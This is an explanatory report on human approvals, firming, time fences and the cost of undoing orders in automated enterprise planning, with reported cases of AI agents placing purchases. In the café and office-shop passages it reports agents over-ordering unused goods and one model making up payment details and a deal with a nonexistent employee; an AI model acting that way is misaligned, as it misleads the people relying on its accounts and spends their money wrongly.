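# Checkpoints and human approvals in automated enterprise planning

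## How automated planning turns a forecast into an order

Enterprise planning means deciding what a company should buy, make and move, in what quantity and by what date. A planning system is software that does much of this work by turning forecasts, stock levels and customer orders into proposed purchases, production and transfers. It runs inside or alongside an ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, the company-wide software that records orders, stock, suppliers and payments. Planning decisions take effect in the ERP system, where purchase orders are created and sent to suppliers.

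Companies have automated parts of the chain from forecast to order for sixty years. A newer addition is the AI agent, an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as placing or changing an order. A wrong quantity in a plan costs little because the next calculation can replace it, but it costs much more once a supplier has acted on it. Companies therefore commonly put a check between the plan and the order, often a person's approval. Designing such checks is an old problem in purchasing and factory control, but agents make it more urgent because they can write an order within seconds, for reasons nobody specified in advance.

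### The calculation

The standard method for working out what to order is material requirements planning (MRP), which Joseph Orlicky developed in 1964. Black & Decker was the first company to use it; about 700 companies had it by 1975 and about 8,000 by 1981. MRP starts from the product, whereas factories had previously mostly reordered a part whenever its stock fell below a set level, regardless of the plans for the products that used it.

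Take a pump maker, an invented company, that plans to build 300 pumps in June. Its bill of materials, the list of parts that go into one pump, includes two shaft seals. Multiplying the number of pumps through the list ("exploding" the bill, in the trade's word) gives a need for 600 seals. Where a part has parts of its own, as a motor does, the software repeats the multiplication one level down, and so on until it reaches things the company buys. It then subtracts what the company already holds or has on order:

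net requirement = need − stock − open orders = 600 − 60 − 40 = 500 seals

(Many companies also add a safety stock to the need. The pump maker keeps none, for simplicity.)

The software starts from the date the company needs the finished product and works back to the dates for its parts, according to *Main Function of MRP*, a guide from SAP, the German maker of one of the most widely used ERP systems. If pump assembly starts on 1 June and the seal supplier needs four weeks, the company has to send the order by 4 May.

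The number of pumps is an input to the calculation. SAP's *Material Requirements Planning in the Logistics Chain* describes a sequence in which the sales department brings in customer orders, planners add a sales forecast, and the resulting demand for finished products triggers the MRP run. So the figure of 500 seals depends on a forecast, a parts list, a stock count and a list of open orders. MRP will carry a mistake in any of them through to the order, and sometimes enlarge it.

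### From proposal to payment

The run produces a planned order, which is a non-binding proposal to buy, make or move something. The next run may change it. For the seals, the planned order is for 500 pieces at €40 each, or €20,000. Before it reaches the supplier, it usually becomes a purchase requisition, which is an internal request to buy, and then a purchase order. SAP treats planned orders and requisitions as internal and changeable, and purchase orders as fixed for planning.

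Firming means fixing a planned order so that planning runs no longer change it, but vendors put this step in different places. SAP's *Converting Planned Orders into Purchase Requisitions* explains that when a planner converts a planned order into a requisition, the system firms the requisition automatically. In Infor's competing product, firming is the conversion itself, according to *Firming Planned Orders*, and a setting determines whether a purchased item gets a requisition or a purchase order. An instruction to check quantities "before firming" therefore means different things in the two systems. Some software also firms orders automatically once their dates fall inside a time fence, a span of days from today with special planning rules.

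The path from forecast to order has also become shorter. In SAP's older software, the production planner was responsible for planned orders and the purchaser for requisitions, so converting a planned order into a requisition passed responsibility from one to the other. SAP's newer cloud system creates requisitions for bought-in materials directly, a change that SAP's *Planned order cannot be created by MRP* presents as a simplification. The change also removes a chance for a second person to check the quantity. It is hard to say how much that person used to catch, since the older software could already convert planned orders in bulk as a background job.

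Some purchases do not go through a requisition. Under a scheduling agreement, a standing contract from which the buyer orders deliveries as needed, MRP can create the delivery lines directly. SAP's guides differ on how binding these lines are. *Main Function of MRP* groups them with the proposals that a later run can change, while *Determining the Procurement Proposal* calls them fixed elements that the company must follow. A buyer would want to resolve this difference before letting software create delivery lines without human review.

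Release is the step that sends an order to a supplier or the shop floor. It often creates a commitment, an action the company cannot undo without paying, breaking a contract or losing time it needs. A supplier then confirms the quantity, price and date or proposes others, delivers the goods and sends an invoice. Before paying, accounts departments commonly compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. This catches a supplier who bills for 600 seals after delivering 500, but it doesn't catch a mistake in the order itself, because all three documents then agree.

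### When an agent writes the order

A fixed calculation gives the same answer every time from the same inputs, and a planner can trace the figure of 500 seals back to its sources. An agent works from less structured inputs, such as a supplier's email. It can interpret the email, choose between suppliers and enter the result in the ERP system, but it may act differently on two emails that mean the same thing.

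Microsoft's agent for purchasing departments, still in preview, does only part of this. According to Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)*, the agent watches a mailbox, separates suppliers' confirmations from their requests for changes, and picks out the fields that would change. It then estimates how the change would affect stock, production schedules and customer deliveries, and labels it as having an impact or none. The purchaser makes the decision. Before applying a change, the purchaser sees the original email, the current record and the proposed new values, and can correct the proposal, according to Microsoft. Human approval is not required as strictly in every case. Microsoft's *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent* lists cancelling an order among the agent's own steps, while emails of unclear intent wait for a person.

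Suppose the pump maker also lets its agent change and send orders. The seal supplier writes that it now sells seals in boxes of 12. The agent changes the unit on the order from pieces to boxes but leaves the quantity at 500. The correct order would have been 42 boxes, which is 504 seals for €20,160. Instead, the agent has ordered 500 boxes, or 6,000 seals for €240,000, which is €220,000 more than planned. At 600 seals a month, the surplus would last about nine months. The quantity and the unit each look reasonable on their own, since 500 is the number in the plan and the supplier does sell by the box.

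Conventional software can make this mistake too. ERP systems store a conversion factor between the unit a company stocks and the unit it buys, and a wrong factor produces a wrong order. But the error is the same every time, and correcting one setting fixes it. An agent may misread one oddly worded email after handling a hundred others correctly, so testing it on ordinary messages offers less assurance.

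In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests agents with real money, put an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini model, in charge of a Stockholm café with a budget of about $21,000. Mona opened accounts with wholesalers and then ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, according to The New Indian Express' *The barista is human*. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of 120 eggs bought for a kitchen without a stove. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the ordering problems to the model's limited working memory, since the agent stopped taking earlier purchases into account once they dropped out of it.

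In MRP terms, the agent did not subtract stock and open orders from gross requirements. A planning system reads both from a database at every run. If Petersson is right, letting a model order from memory caused much of the problem. Requiring the agent to check a stock record before each order would guard against that, but it would not prevent the agent from buying eggs that nobody can cook. The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the bill for running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

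Better records would not prevent every such failure. In spring 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs let an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small office shop for a month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money* reports that the model made up payment details and imagined a deal with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. Newer models are much more capable, so the episode is weak evidence of how often this happens now. It does illustrate a kind of error that MRP cannot make, because MRP will calculate a wrong number from bad data but cannot invent a conversation with a supplier.

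### Three ways to involve people

A company can have a person approve each action, so that the agent prepares the seal order but a purchaser must accept it before it goes to the supplier. The company can instead have a person watch and intervene. The agent then sends orders itself, and a planner follows them on a screen and can stop or reverse them, which helps only if the planner notices the 500 boxes before the supplier ships them. Or the company can set limits in advance, so that the agent buys seals freely up to some amount and the ERP system blocks anything larger.

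Arrangements in which people approve actions are usually called "human in the loop", and those in which people watch are called "human on the loop", but both labels are used loosely. Supply Chain Management Review's *From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (2026) describes a consumer-goods manufacturer whose monitoring agent detected orders in one region running more than 5% above plan. Other agents revised the forecast, projected a stockout within 14 days and recommended moving 1,000 units from a central warehouse. The article calls this "on the loop", but planners still had to approve the transfer, so by the definitions above it is approval of each action with automated monitoring. A company comparing products can't learn from the label what happens if nobody responds, so it needs to ask.

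Software can act within limits without AI. For example, nightly jobs have long converted planned orders into requisitions. Letting AI agents act this way requires more safeguards. Varma, a Gartner analyst quoted in Digital Terminal's *Gartner Predicts 40% of Enterprises Will Decommission Autonomous AI Agents by 2027*, lists continuous monitoring, fast ways to reverse actions and circuit breakers that halt an agent when it crosses a threshold.

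A checkpoint is a point at which a process cannot continue until it passes a check by a person or software. An approval is a checkpoint at which a named person, or a reviewer acting for one, accepts, changes or rejects a proposed action. A trigger is the rule that decides which actions go to review, based on criteria such as an amount, a deviation from normal or a low confidence score. A hard limit is a bound enforced by software that the planning agent cannot exceed, whatever its reasoning. A trigger at €50,000 would send the seal order to a purchaser, who may be busy and accept it. A hard limit at €50,000 would block the seal order, but it would also block a legitimate order for €60,000.

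### How far companies let agents go

Agents are still uncommon in planning and purchasing, though estimates vary with what is counted. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, estimated in April that 5% of enterprises using supply-chain software had adopted its agentic features in 2025. Blue Yonder, which sells such software, found 8% using agentic AI in its 2026 survey, against 45% using machine learning, according to SalesTechStar's *Blue Yonder Survey*. A survey of 1,000 senior executives in 13 countries by the consultancy Capgemini put the figure at 22%, up from 16% a year earlier, according to MHL News' *Reinventing Supply Chains with Human-Agent Operations*. Capgemini counted pilots, which probably explains much of the gap. Some of the reported agents may also be ordinary automation sold under the new name, a practice called "agent washing" that Gartner (2026) warned buyers of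 planning software about in May.

HFS Research's *The supply chain AI debate is over*, written with the services firm Genpact, reports that 83% of supply-chain organisations are investing in some form of AI, but only 13% have completed deployment in even one area. Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025 and found that 17% were redesigning their processes around AI straight away, while the rest were moving more gradually.

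Most executives also want people to make the final decisions. The Shelby Report (2026) described a January 2026 survey of 514 leaders by RELEX, another planning-software vendor, in which 54% preferred AI to recommend and people to decide, and 10% would trust AI to decide fully independently. The 10% figure is easier to believe because RELEX would benefit from a higher one. In Capgemini's survey, 84% wanted people to keep the authority to validate AI decisions, and the share expecting fully automated supply chains within three to five years fell from 37% to 25%.

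Individual companies describe keeping human approval for higher-stakes decisions. David Vallejo, who heads SAP's digital supply chain business, told TechTarget that customers want a person to approve decisions that involve several companies and affect promises to customers, while many lower-impact decisions can run "lights out". Vallejo, whose company sells the technology, also thinks it is ahead of customers' trust in it. Josh Medow, whose company Mercury ships medical samples, told the same outlet that Mercury had made its AI tools more reliable by narrowing what they may do, and that it would not use them autonomously where many parties are involved. Deloitte, by contrast, points to large-scale use at the freight broker C.H. Robinson, whose thirty-odd agents handled more than three million shipment tasks in 2025, but it is unclear from that count how many of the tasks committed anyone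 to spend money.

In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would resolve 60% of supply-chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031, and in April it expected 60% of enterprises using supply-chain software to have agentic features by 2030. By October it was more cautious. Among organisations that automate some of their planning, it expected only 5% to make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously by 2030, as Gibson (2026) reported in *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth*. These predictions can all come true, because companies can have agentic features without letting them make decisions, and can automate the rerouting of a late truck while people still set next quarter's production. The October figure is the most relevant to planning and purchasing, and it implies that people will go on approving most decisions for some years.

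Few companies have fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve. MHL News' *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain* reports that 18% had done so in a Gartner survey of chief procurement officers and their leadership teams at organisations with at least $500 million in revenue. Of the seven changes in the survey that prepare a purchasing department for AI, this was the least common.

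## When a planned order becomes costly to undo

An order is a commitment to the extent that undoing it would lose the company money, break a contract or use up time it needs. Few orders go from freely reversible to irrevocable in a single step, so it helps to ask how much the company would lose by undoing an order at a given moment. That loss is what remains after the company takes its least damaging option, which may be to correct or cancel the order, or to resell or keep what it ordered.

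The pump maker's 500 boxes of seals exceed the plan by €220,000. A planner can correct the quantity at no cost while it is only a line in the plan. If the supplier charges 20% for cancelling confirmed goods, the mistake costs €44,000 to undo once the supplier has confirmed the order. If the supplier takes nothing back after delivery and other buyers would pay 40% of the price, reselling the excess loses 60% of its value, or €132,000.

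The last figure applies only if the pump maker cannot use the seals, perhaps because a new pump with a different seal goes into production in July. If the old pump stayed in production, the company could use the surplus and would lose only storage costs and interest. The cost of undoing an order therefore depends partly on plans that are not recorded in the order.

The cost of undoing an order rises in jumps, mostly when somebody outside the company acts. In many legal systems a purchase order is an offer that the buyer can withdraw until the supplier accepts it, so an order may be free to undo for a while after release. A pump maker that orders 500 boxes by mistake might have two days to notice if a clerk at the supplier confirms orders by hand, but only a second if the supplier's software confirms them automatically.

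### Reversing an action and compensating for it

Correcting a plan and paying a cancellation charge are different kinds of remedy, a distinction database researchers have also made. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, distinguished changes to records, which a system can undo, from "real" actions such as dispensing cash, which it cannot. Once a transaction is complete, only another transaction can alter its result. If a company has underpaid someone, for example, it makes a second payment. Gray called this a compensating transaction and noted that bookkeepers had always worked this way, leaving the wrong entry in the books and adding a correcting one.

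A long transaction ties up database resources and delays shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting it into a sequence of short transactions, a "saga", between which other work can run. If the sequence cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the completed steps. A purchase fits this pattern because no company can lock its records for the four weeks a supplier needs. The buyer reserves budget, places the order and books a truck. If the supplier then drops out, the buyer releases the budget and cancels the truck, perhaps for a fee.

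Some losses cannot be remedied. An hour of machine time spent on the wrong part cannot be recovered, and a supplier who has seen a competitor's price by mistake will remember it.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies the actions of AI agents in the same way, and gives a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee as an example of a compensable action. It proves that if the user's wishes change after an agent has taken such an action, no planning can avoid the cost. This follows directly from the definitions, but it is useful for deciding what to improve. A better model may misread fewer emails, but it cannot make a confirmed order cheaper to cancel. Better cancellation terms can reduce the cost of a change, and so can a process that delays the binding step.

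*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) considers an action fully reversible only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Entering a wrong unit in the ERP system can meet all three conditions, but it fails the last one once the supplier opens the order, even if the purchaser corrects the record a minute later.

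Restoring an earlier state can also erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit text files, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried to remove the program's edit. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all eight tests. A procedure that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits were on the same line. Similarly, restoring this morning's copy of an ERP database to remove an order for 500 boxes would also remove every order that colleagues have entered since.

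Labeling an agent's tools as reversible or not is harder than it looks. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, from "no effect" to "irreversible". When one of the researchers reviewed a sample with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. Even with shared assumptions, a tool that edits purchase orders has no single right label, because the same edit can be reversed before the order is released but at best compensated for after it is confirmed.

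Designers of agents have paid little attention to undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. It recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it. If the pump maker's agent had stored its reading of the supplier's email with the order, a purchaser who found the mistake could look up every other order based on the same reading.

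### How planning software marks the boundary

Planning software generally relies on dates instead of calculating what an order would cost to undo, because an order due next week usually costs more to change than one due in autumn. These dates take the form of time fences, a term that covers settings with opposite effects.

In SAP's software, a planning time fence is a period in which the planning run leaves existing order proposals alone and only a person can change them. The pump maker might set a four-week fence (20 working days) for seals, since SAP's *Planning Time Fence* advises taking the longest lead time into account. The system counts the working days from the date of the run, so the end of the fence keeps moving forward and orders enter it simply because time passes.

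A setting called the firming type determines what happens then. SAP's *Firming Type*, a guide to an older release, lists five. One turns automatic firming off. The other four combine two choices: whether the system firms existing proposals as they enter the fence, and how it handles a new need inside the fence. The system either creates a proposal dated at the end of the fence or creates nothing and leaves the shortage for a planner. SAP's *Examining Additional Topics in Production Planning*, a course on its current software, describes the end-of-fence option.

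Suppose that on 4 May a customer orders 50 extra pumps, with assembly due to start on 18 May. The pumps need 100 seals, but the planning time fence runs to 1 June. Depending on its setting, the system either proposes 100 seals for 1 June, two weeks too late, or proposes nothing. Neither setting changes the existing plan, and a person has to decide whether to pay for a rush delivery.

According to SAP's *Firming Procurement Proposals*, the system also firms any proposal that someone has created or changed manually, whatever its date. This protects a planner's changes when they reflect information missing from the forecast. But if an agent changes a planned order from 500 pieces to 500 boxes, and the system registers the edit as manual, the next planning run will leave the error in place instead of calculating 500 pieces again.

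A firmed order in this sense may still cost nothing to cancel, because firming controls what the software does, not what the company owes. SAP's scheduling agreements come closer to measuring commitment by dividing the delivery schedule into three zones. According to SAP, a buyer who cancels a delivery in the nearest zone, called "firm", can owe the supplier both production and material costs. In the next zone, called "trade-off", the buyer owes only the material costs. Deliveries in the third zone are a forecast. The zones partly explain why SAP's guides sometimes describe these delivery lines as changeable and sometimes as fixed.

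The system counts the end of both the firm zone and the trade-off zone from today, so a buyer who wants two firm weeks followed by four trade-off weeks must enter 14 and 42 days. SAP's training example, about a buyer of cement, has a two-week firm zone and a four-week trade-off zone of 28 days, but entering 28 would produce a trade-off zone of only two weeks. A separate setting determines whether planning runs can change lines in these zones, so the software may be able to change a delivery that already binds the company.

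With one SAP option, the system firms the quantity last sent to the supplier when a delivery line enters the fence. In SAP's example, the company sends the supplier a line for 100 pieces, and the next planning run reduces it to 80, but nobody sends the change. The system firms 100, which is sensible because the supplier is working on that quantity.

In Microsoft's Dynamics 365, as in Infor's software, firming converts a planned order into an actual one. According to Microsoft's *Firm planned orders*, the result is a purchase, transfer or production order. SAP's firming is closer to the "Approved" status in Dynamics, as MSDynamicsWorld's *Using Approved Planned Orders in Microsoft Dynamics AX 2012* explains for an earlier version. A new planned order has the status "Unprocessed", and the next planning run deletes it and recalculates. A planner who wants to keep an order, or an edit to it,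 marks it "Approved", and later runs leave it unchanged. Planners can mark orders they have decided against as "Completed", but Microsoft notes that the system treats this status exactly like "Unprocessed".

The "Approved" step for planned orders is optional, although its name suggests a checkpoint. According to Microsoft, planned orders have no approval workflow of their own, whereas requisitions and purchase orders do.

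Dynamics offers three ways to firm:

- A planner selects orders and firms them. A button labelled "Firm all" takes every order listed on the page, whichever boxes the planner has ticked.
- The planning run firms orders automatically when their date falls inside a firming time fence.
- A scheduled job firms every order that matches a query, such as all orders for one supplier. Microsoft warns that careless use can create "massive numbers of unwanted" orders and tells users to preview the list first. Nobody sees a preview when the job runs overnight.

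The firming fence in Dynamics makes the system create orders without being asked, whereas SAP's planning fence stops the system from changing them. A consultant used to SAP who enters 28 days in Dynamics to keep seal orders steady has instead told the system to create every seal order due to go out in the next four weeks. If the company has set up an approval workflow, those purchase orders may still have to pass it before they reach a supplier.

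Even within Dynamics, the same fence length can have different effects. The current planning engine applies the fence to the date an order must go out, while the older one applies it to the date the goods must arrive. The pump maker needs its seals on 1 June and must order them by 4 May. To have the order created a week before that deadline, on 27 April, it needs a fence of 7 days in the current engine but 35 days in the older one. If it moves to the current engine and keeps the 35 days, the system will create the order on 30 March. The company then loses four weeks in which it could have changed the quantity at no cost if the forecast improved.

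### What freezing a schedule costs

Fences exist mainly because planning runs change the schedule too often. Each run uses new forecasts and extends a little further into the future, and a small change to the pump schedule can move orders for motors, seals and castings. Planners call this nervousness. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied how much a company can reduce it by freezing the near-term part of its schedule, and at what cost.

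*A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* (Blackburn, Kropp and Millen, 1986) compared five remedies in simulations. Under most conditions, the best two were freezing the schedule and having the software count a penalty for changes, so that it made only worthwhile ones. Extra safety stock wasn't worth its cost. *Freezing the Master Production Schedule Under Rolling Planning Horizons* (Sridharan, Berry and Udayabhanu, 1987) found that a company could freeze up to half of its planning horizon with only a marginal effect on production and inventory costs. Freezing a set number of orders worked better than freezing a set number of weeks, although the fences in SAP and Dynamics are set in days.

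The finding about half the horizon probably doesn't carry over to most companies, because Blackburn and colleagues left uncertain demand out of their simulations. *Alternative approaches for reducing schedule instability in multistage manufacturing under demand uncertainty* (1995) observed that earlier studies had almost always assumed known demand and products with a single level of parts. When *Freezing the master production schedule under single resource constraint and demand uncertainty* (2003) added uncertain demand and limited capacity, the choice of freezing settings had a significant effect on total cost. A company with volatile sales would have to calculate that effect from its own data.

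This research is also limited to what a company loses by ignoring new information about demand, and doesn't include orders that were wrong from the start. A freeze is worse for those orders because it prevents the next run from correcting them. If the forecast for June pumps contains a typing error, somebody needs to find it before the seal order enters the fence.

Later work suggests that companies can get some of the stability without a long freeze. *Analytical Planning Stability Research* (Inderfurth, 2024) reviews mathematical studies of simple cases with one product and one stage. In these models, the safety margin that protects customer service has no effect on stability, so a company need not sacrifice customer service for stability, or the reverse. The size and timing of orders do affect stability. Under one common rule, a company orders in fixed lots whenever stock falls below a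 set level. Its plans about whether to order at all change most when a lot covers between one and two periods of demand. For a pump maker that plans monthly and uses 600 seals a month, this is a lot of 600 to 1,200 seals. Ordering at fixed intervals makes plans more stable, but it is less flexible and often more expensive.

*Revisiting rescheduling* found that when retailers smooth their orders and account for the smoothing in the forecasts they send the manufacturer, inventory costs fall and the manufacturer replans less. *Enhancing Rolling Horizon Production Planning Through Stochastic Optimization* (2024) calculates one set of production quantities against many possible levels of demand, but turns only the first period's quantities into orders. According to its analysis, this keeps the plan as stable as a longer freeze would, while leaving later periods open. This kind of approach is better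 than a freeze for correcting errors, because a planner can still fix a wrong quantity in a later period before it becomes an order.

### When a machine's mistake binds the company

The pump maker owes €44,000 for cancelling only if it has a contract for 500 boxes. The law gives the company limited room to argue that nobody there meant to order them.

In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, lets software form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed it. The act's error rule mainly protects individuals who make mistakes when dealing with another party's automated system. They can escape the consequences if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, but they must also report it promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from it. The rule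 may cover somebody who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a supplier's website, but it does not cover a company whose own agent mistakenly orders by the box.

Another part of the same rule is more useful to companies. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, the party that followed it can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. The official commentary gives the example of a buyer's computer system that turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000. The pump maker and its supplier could agree that the supplier will query any order above three times the usual quantity. If the supplier skipped the query, the pump maker would have a good case for avoiding the excess. Under the act, the contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern errors outside these rules.

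Singapore's Court of Appeal applied the law of mistake to trading software in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2, which traded on the exchange by algorithm, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate, for when there were almost no other offers. The exchange was automatically closing other customers' positions, and it bought ether for them at that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

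The court held by four to one that Quoine had no right to do so. A party can escape a contract for its own mistake if the other side knew of the mistake. Because software cannot know anything, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known, from writing the program up to the time of the trades, and found that the programmer had not known anyone would trade by mistake. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked instead what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and almost anyone would have seen that something had gone wrong.

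Under the majority's approach, the pump maker's chances depend on who or what receives the order. If a clerk at the supplier reads "500 boxes", remembers that this customer buys about 500 pieces and confirms anyway, the supplier has a weak claim to the money. If ordinary software confirms the order, there may be nobody whose knowledge counts. The ruling concerned deterministic programs, which always respond the same way to the same input. It left open whose knowledge matters when the program is an AI agent whose response the programmer could not have predicted.

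The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), attributes an automated system's actions to the party that uses it, even if the result was unexpected, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

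The seal order might well meet both conditions, since the supplier had sold this customer single seals and suddenly received an order for twelve times as many. The pump maker's case would be weaker if its agent had confused units before, or if a purchaser had reviewed and approved the order for 500 boxes. But a model law has no force until a country enacts it, so a company should assume that its agent's orders bind it unless its contracts provide otherwise.

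### Two hard cases

Some actions are not formally binding but still cost money to undo. Suppose the pump maker sends its supplier a forecast marked as non-binding, and an error inflates the quantity for August. The supplier spends €22,000 on rubber for seals that nobody will order. If the contract has a trade-off zone and the August deliveries have entered it, the pump maker owes the €22,000, and the forecast has become a commitment. If the deliveries are still in the planning zone, the supplier has no such claim under SAP's standard terms. It then bears the loss, though it may recover some of it through higher prices or trust the next forecast less. The forecast is not yet a commitment by the definition used here, but the pump maker would still be unwise to assume that a wrong forecast has no consequences for it.

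The forecast can also become binding just because time passes. If the trade-off zone ends 60 days from today, a delivery planned for day 61 is still a forecast today but becomes a liability tomorrow. No one releases an order, so a check that covers only new purchase orders will miss the change. The pump maker would have to review each delivery line before its date enters the zone.

An order can also be costly to undo even when cancelling it is free. Suppose the supplier has one production slot left in May, and the agent fills it with seals for a pump that the company will not build until August. The contract allows free cancellation until dispatch. If a purchaser notices the next morning and calls the supplier, the slot can probably be switched to the seals needed for June. Once the supplier has made the wrong seals, the slot is gone, although the company can still cancel for free. The June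 pumps are then delayed by four weeks, and at an assumed late-delivery penalty of €1,000 a day, the company loses €28,000. An agent that checked only the cancellation terms would have classed the order as safe. To detect the risk, it would also have had to check what else needed that slot.

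## How a small planning error grows

The cost of a wrong order depends on how binding the order has become and how large the error has grown. The parts list can multiply an error, a stored setting can repeat it in every planning run, and a late delivery can prompt further orders that make the delay worse. In a long process, small chances of error at each step also add up.

### Through the parts list

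The pump maker builds one motor for each pump, and each motor contains two bearings and eight screws, among other parts. If a clerk enters two motors per pump instead of one, the software plans for 600 motors in June instead of 300. It then adds 600 bearings and 2,400 screws for the extra motors. A mistake in the number of screws per motor would affect only the screws. Errors near the top of the list therefore tend to do the most damage, and the forecast is above the whole list because the quantity of every part depends on it.

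Subtracting stock can also make an error larger in relative terms. If the sales department forecasts 330 pumps instead of 300, which is 10% too many, the need for seals rises from 600 to 660. With 100 seals in stock or on order, the planned order rises from 500 to 560, or 12%. If the company already had 540 seals, the planned order would rise from 60 to 120, so the same 10% error would double it. In general:

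relative error in the order = relative error in the need × need ÷ net requirement

The surplus is 60 seals, worth €2,400, in both cases, so the doubling is less serious for the pump maker than it looks. But the supplier sees only the orders and may conclude that demand has doubled.

### Through a stored setting

Planning runs use master data, the standing records of parts, lead times, lot sizes and suppliers. Unlike an error in the June forecast, which affects only that month, an error in master data affects every run until someone corrects it.

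How fast the damage builds up depends on how the company records what it uses. Suppose, ignoring any opening stock, that the parts list gives three seals per pump instead of two. In the first month the software orders 900 seals and the factory uses 600. If workers record the seals they actually take, the software counts 300 left over and orders only 600 the next month, so the surplus stays at 300.

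Many factories instead have the software deduct parts automatically when a product is finished, a method called backflushing. It uses the same wrong parts list, so it deducts 900 seals, records an empty shelf and orders 900 again. After six months the company has 1,800 surplus seals, worth €72,000, none of which appear in its records. Comparing the new order with the parts list or last month's order would not reveal the error, because all three contain it, so somebody has to count the seals.

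### Through late deliveries

Now suppose the seal supplier has ten customers like the pump maker, each using 150 seals a week, and can make exactly 1,500 a week. A machine breaks down for two weeks, and the lead time rises from four weeks to six. Each customer enters the new lead time in its planning system, which immediately orders 300 extra seals to cover the two additional weeks. The extra orders total 3,000 seals, which is two more weeks of work for the supplier, so the lead time rises to eight weeks. If the customers all update their systems again, it rises to ten.

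Nobody is using more seals than before, and each customer's calculation is correct for the lead time the customer was given. The spiral depends on the supplier having no spare capacity and on customers reacting fully to the longer lead time. A customer who treated the breakdown as temporary and left the lead-time setting alone would get some seals late but would not lengthen the queue.

### Over many steps

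An agent that handles a purchase may read an email, look up a part, compare suppliers, convert units and fill in a dozen fields. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n steps is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each of 50 steps has a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces that chance to 4.9%. The formula assumes that nothing catches an error along the way, and it doesn't measure how serious an error would be.

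It also fails when errors share a cause. Suppose 50 order lines all use one conversion factor, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one wrong line is then only 1%, but if one is wrong, all 50 are. The expected number of wrong lines is 0.5, the same as if the errors were independent, but the company has a rare large problem instead of frequent small ones. A purchaser who checked a single line would find the shared error immediately but would probably miss an independent one.

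Planning steps are rarely independent, because today's order changes the stock that tomorrow's decision starts from. Researchers have a standard way to study this dependence.

### AI agents in the Beer Game

The Beer Game is a management exercise from around 1960 in which four players run a supply chain for beer: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how much to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players may not talk to each other. Orders and deliveries take time, so a player who forgets about beer already on its way will order it again. Human teams usually produce a "bullwhip effect", in which a small change in customer demand causes larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain.

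In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent in each of the four roles. An order took one week to reach the supplier, and the beer took two more weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock cost $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer cost $1. Customers bought four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. To measure reliability, the researchers ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping demand and instructions identical. In the table, variation is the standard deviation of total cost as a share of the average.

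| Agents | Average cost | Worst run | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about $1,240 | about $1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after joint training | $952 | $1,353 | 13% |

The worst run with GPT-5 mini or Llama cost more than twice the average, although nothing about the task had changed.

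The study's main result is that agents cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams. In a 20-week version of the game, the best agents incurred costs of $652, while the students averaged $3,207. A few bad teams raised the students' average. Compared with the median team's $1,735, the saving was 62%, and GPT-5 mini without any help did worse than that team, at $2,142. The researchers also excluded one team that ran up $208,920, far more than any of these agents. It is unclear which model achieved the $652, because the text names Qwen-3 4B but the detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B.

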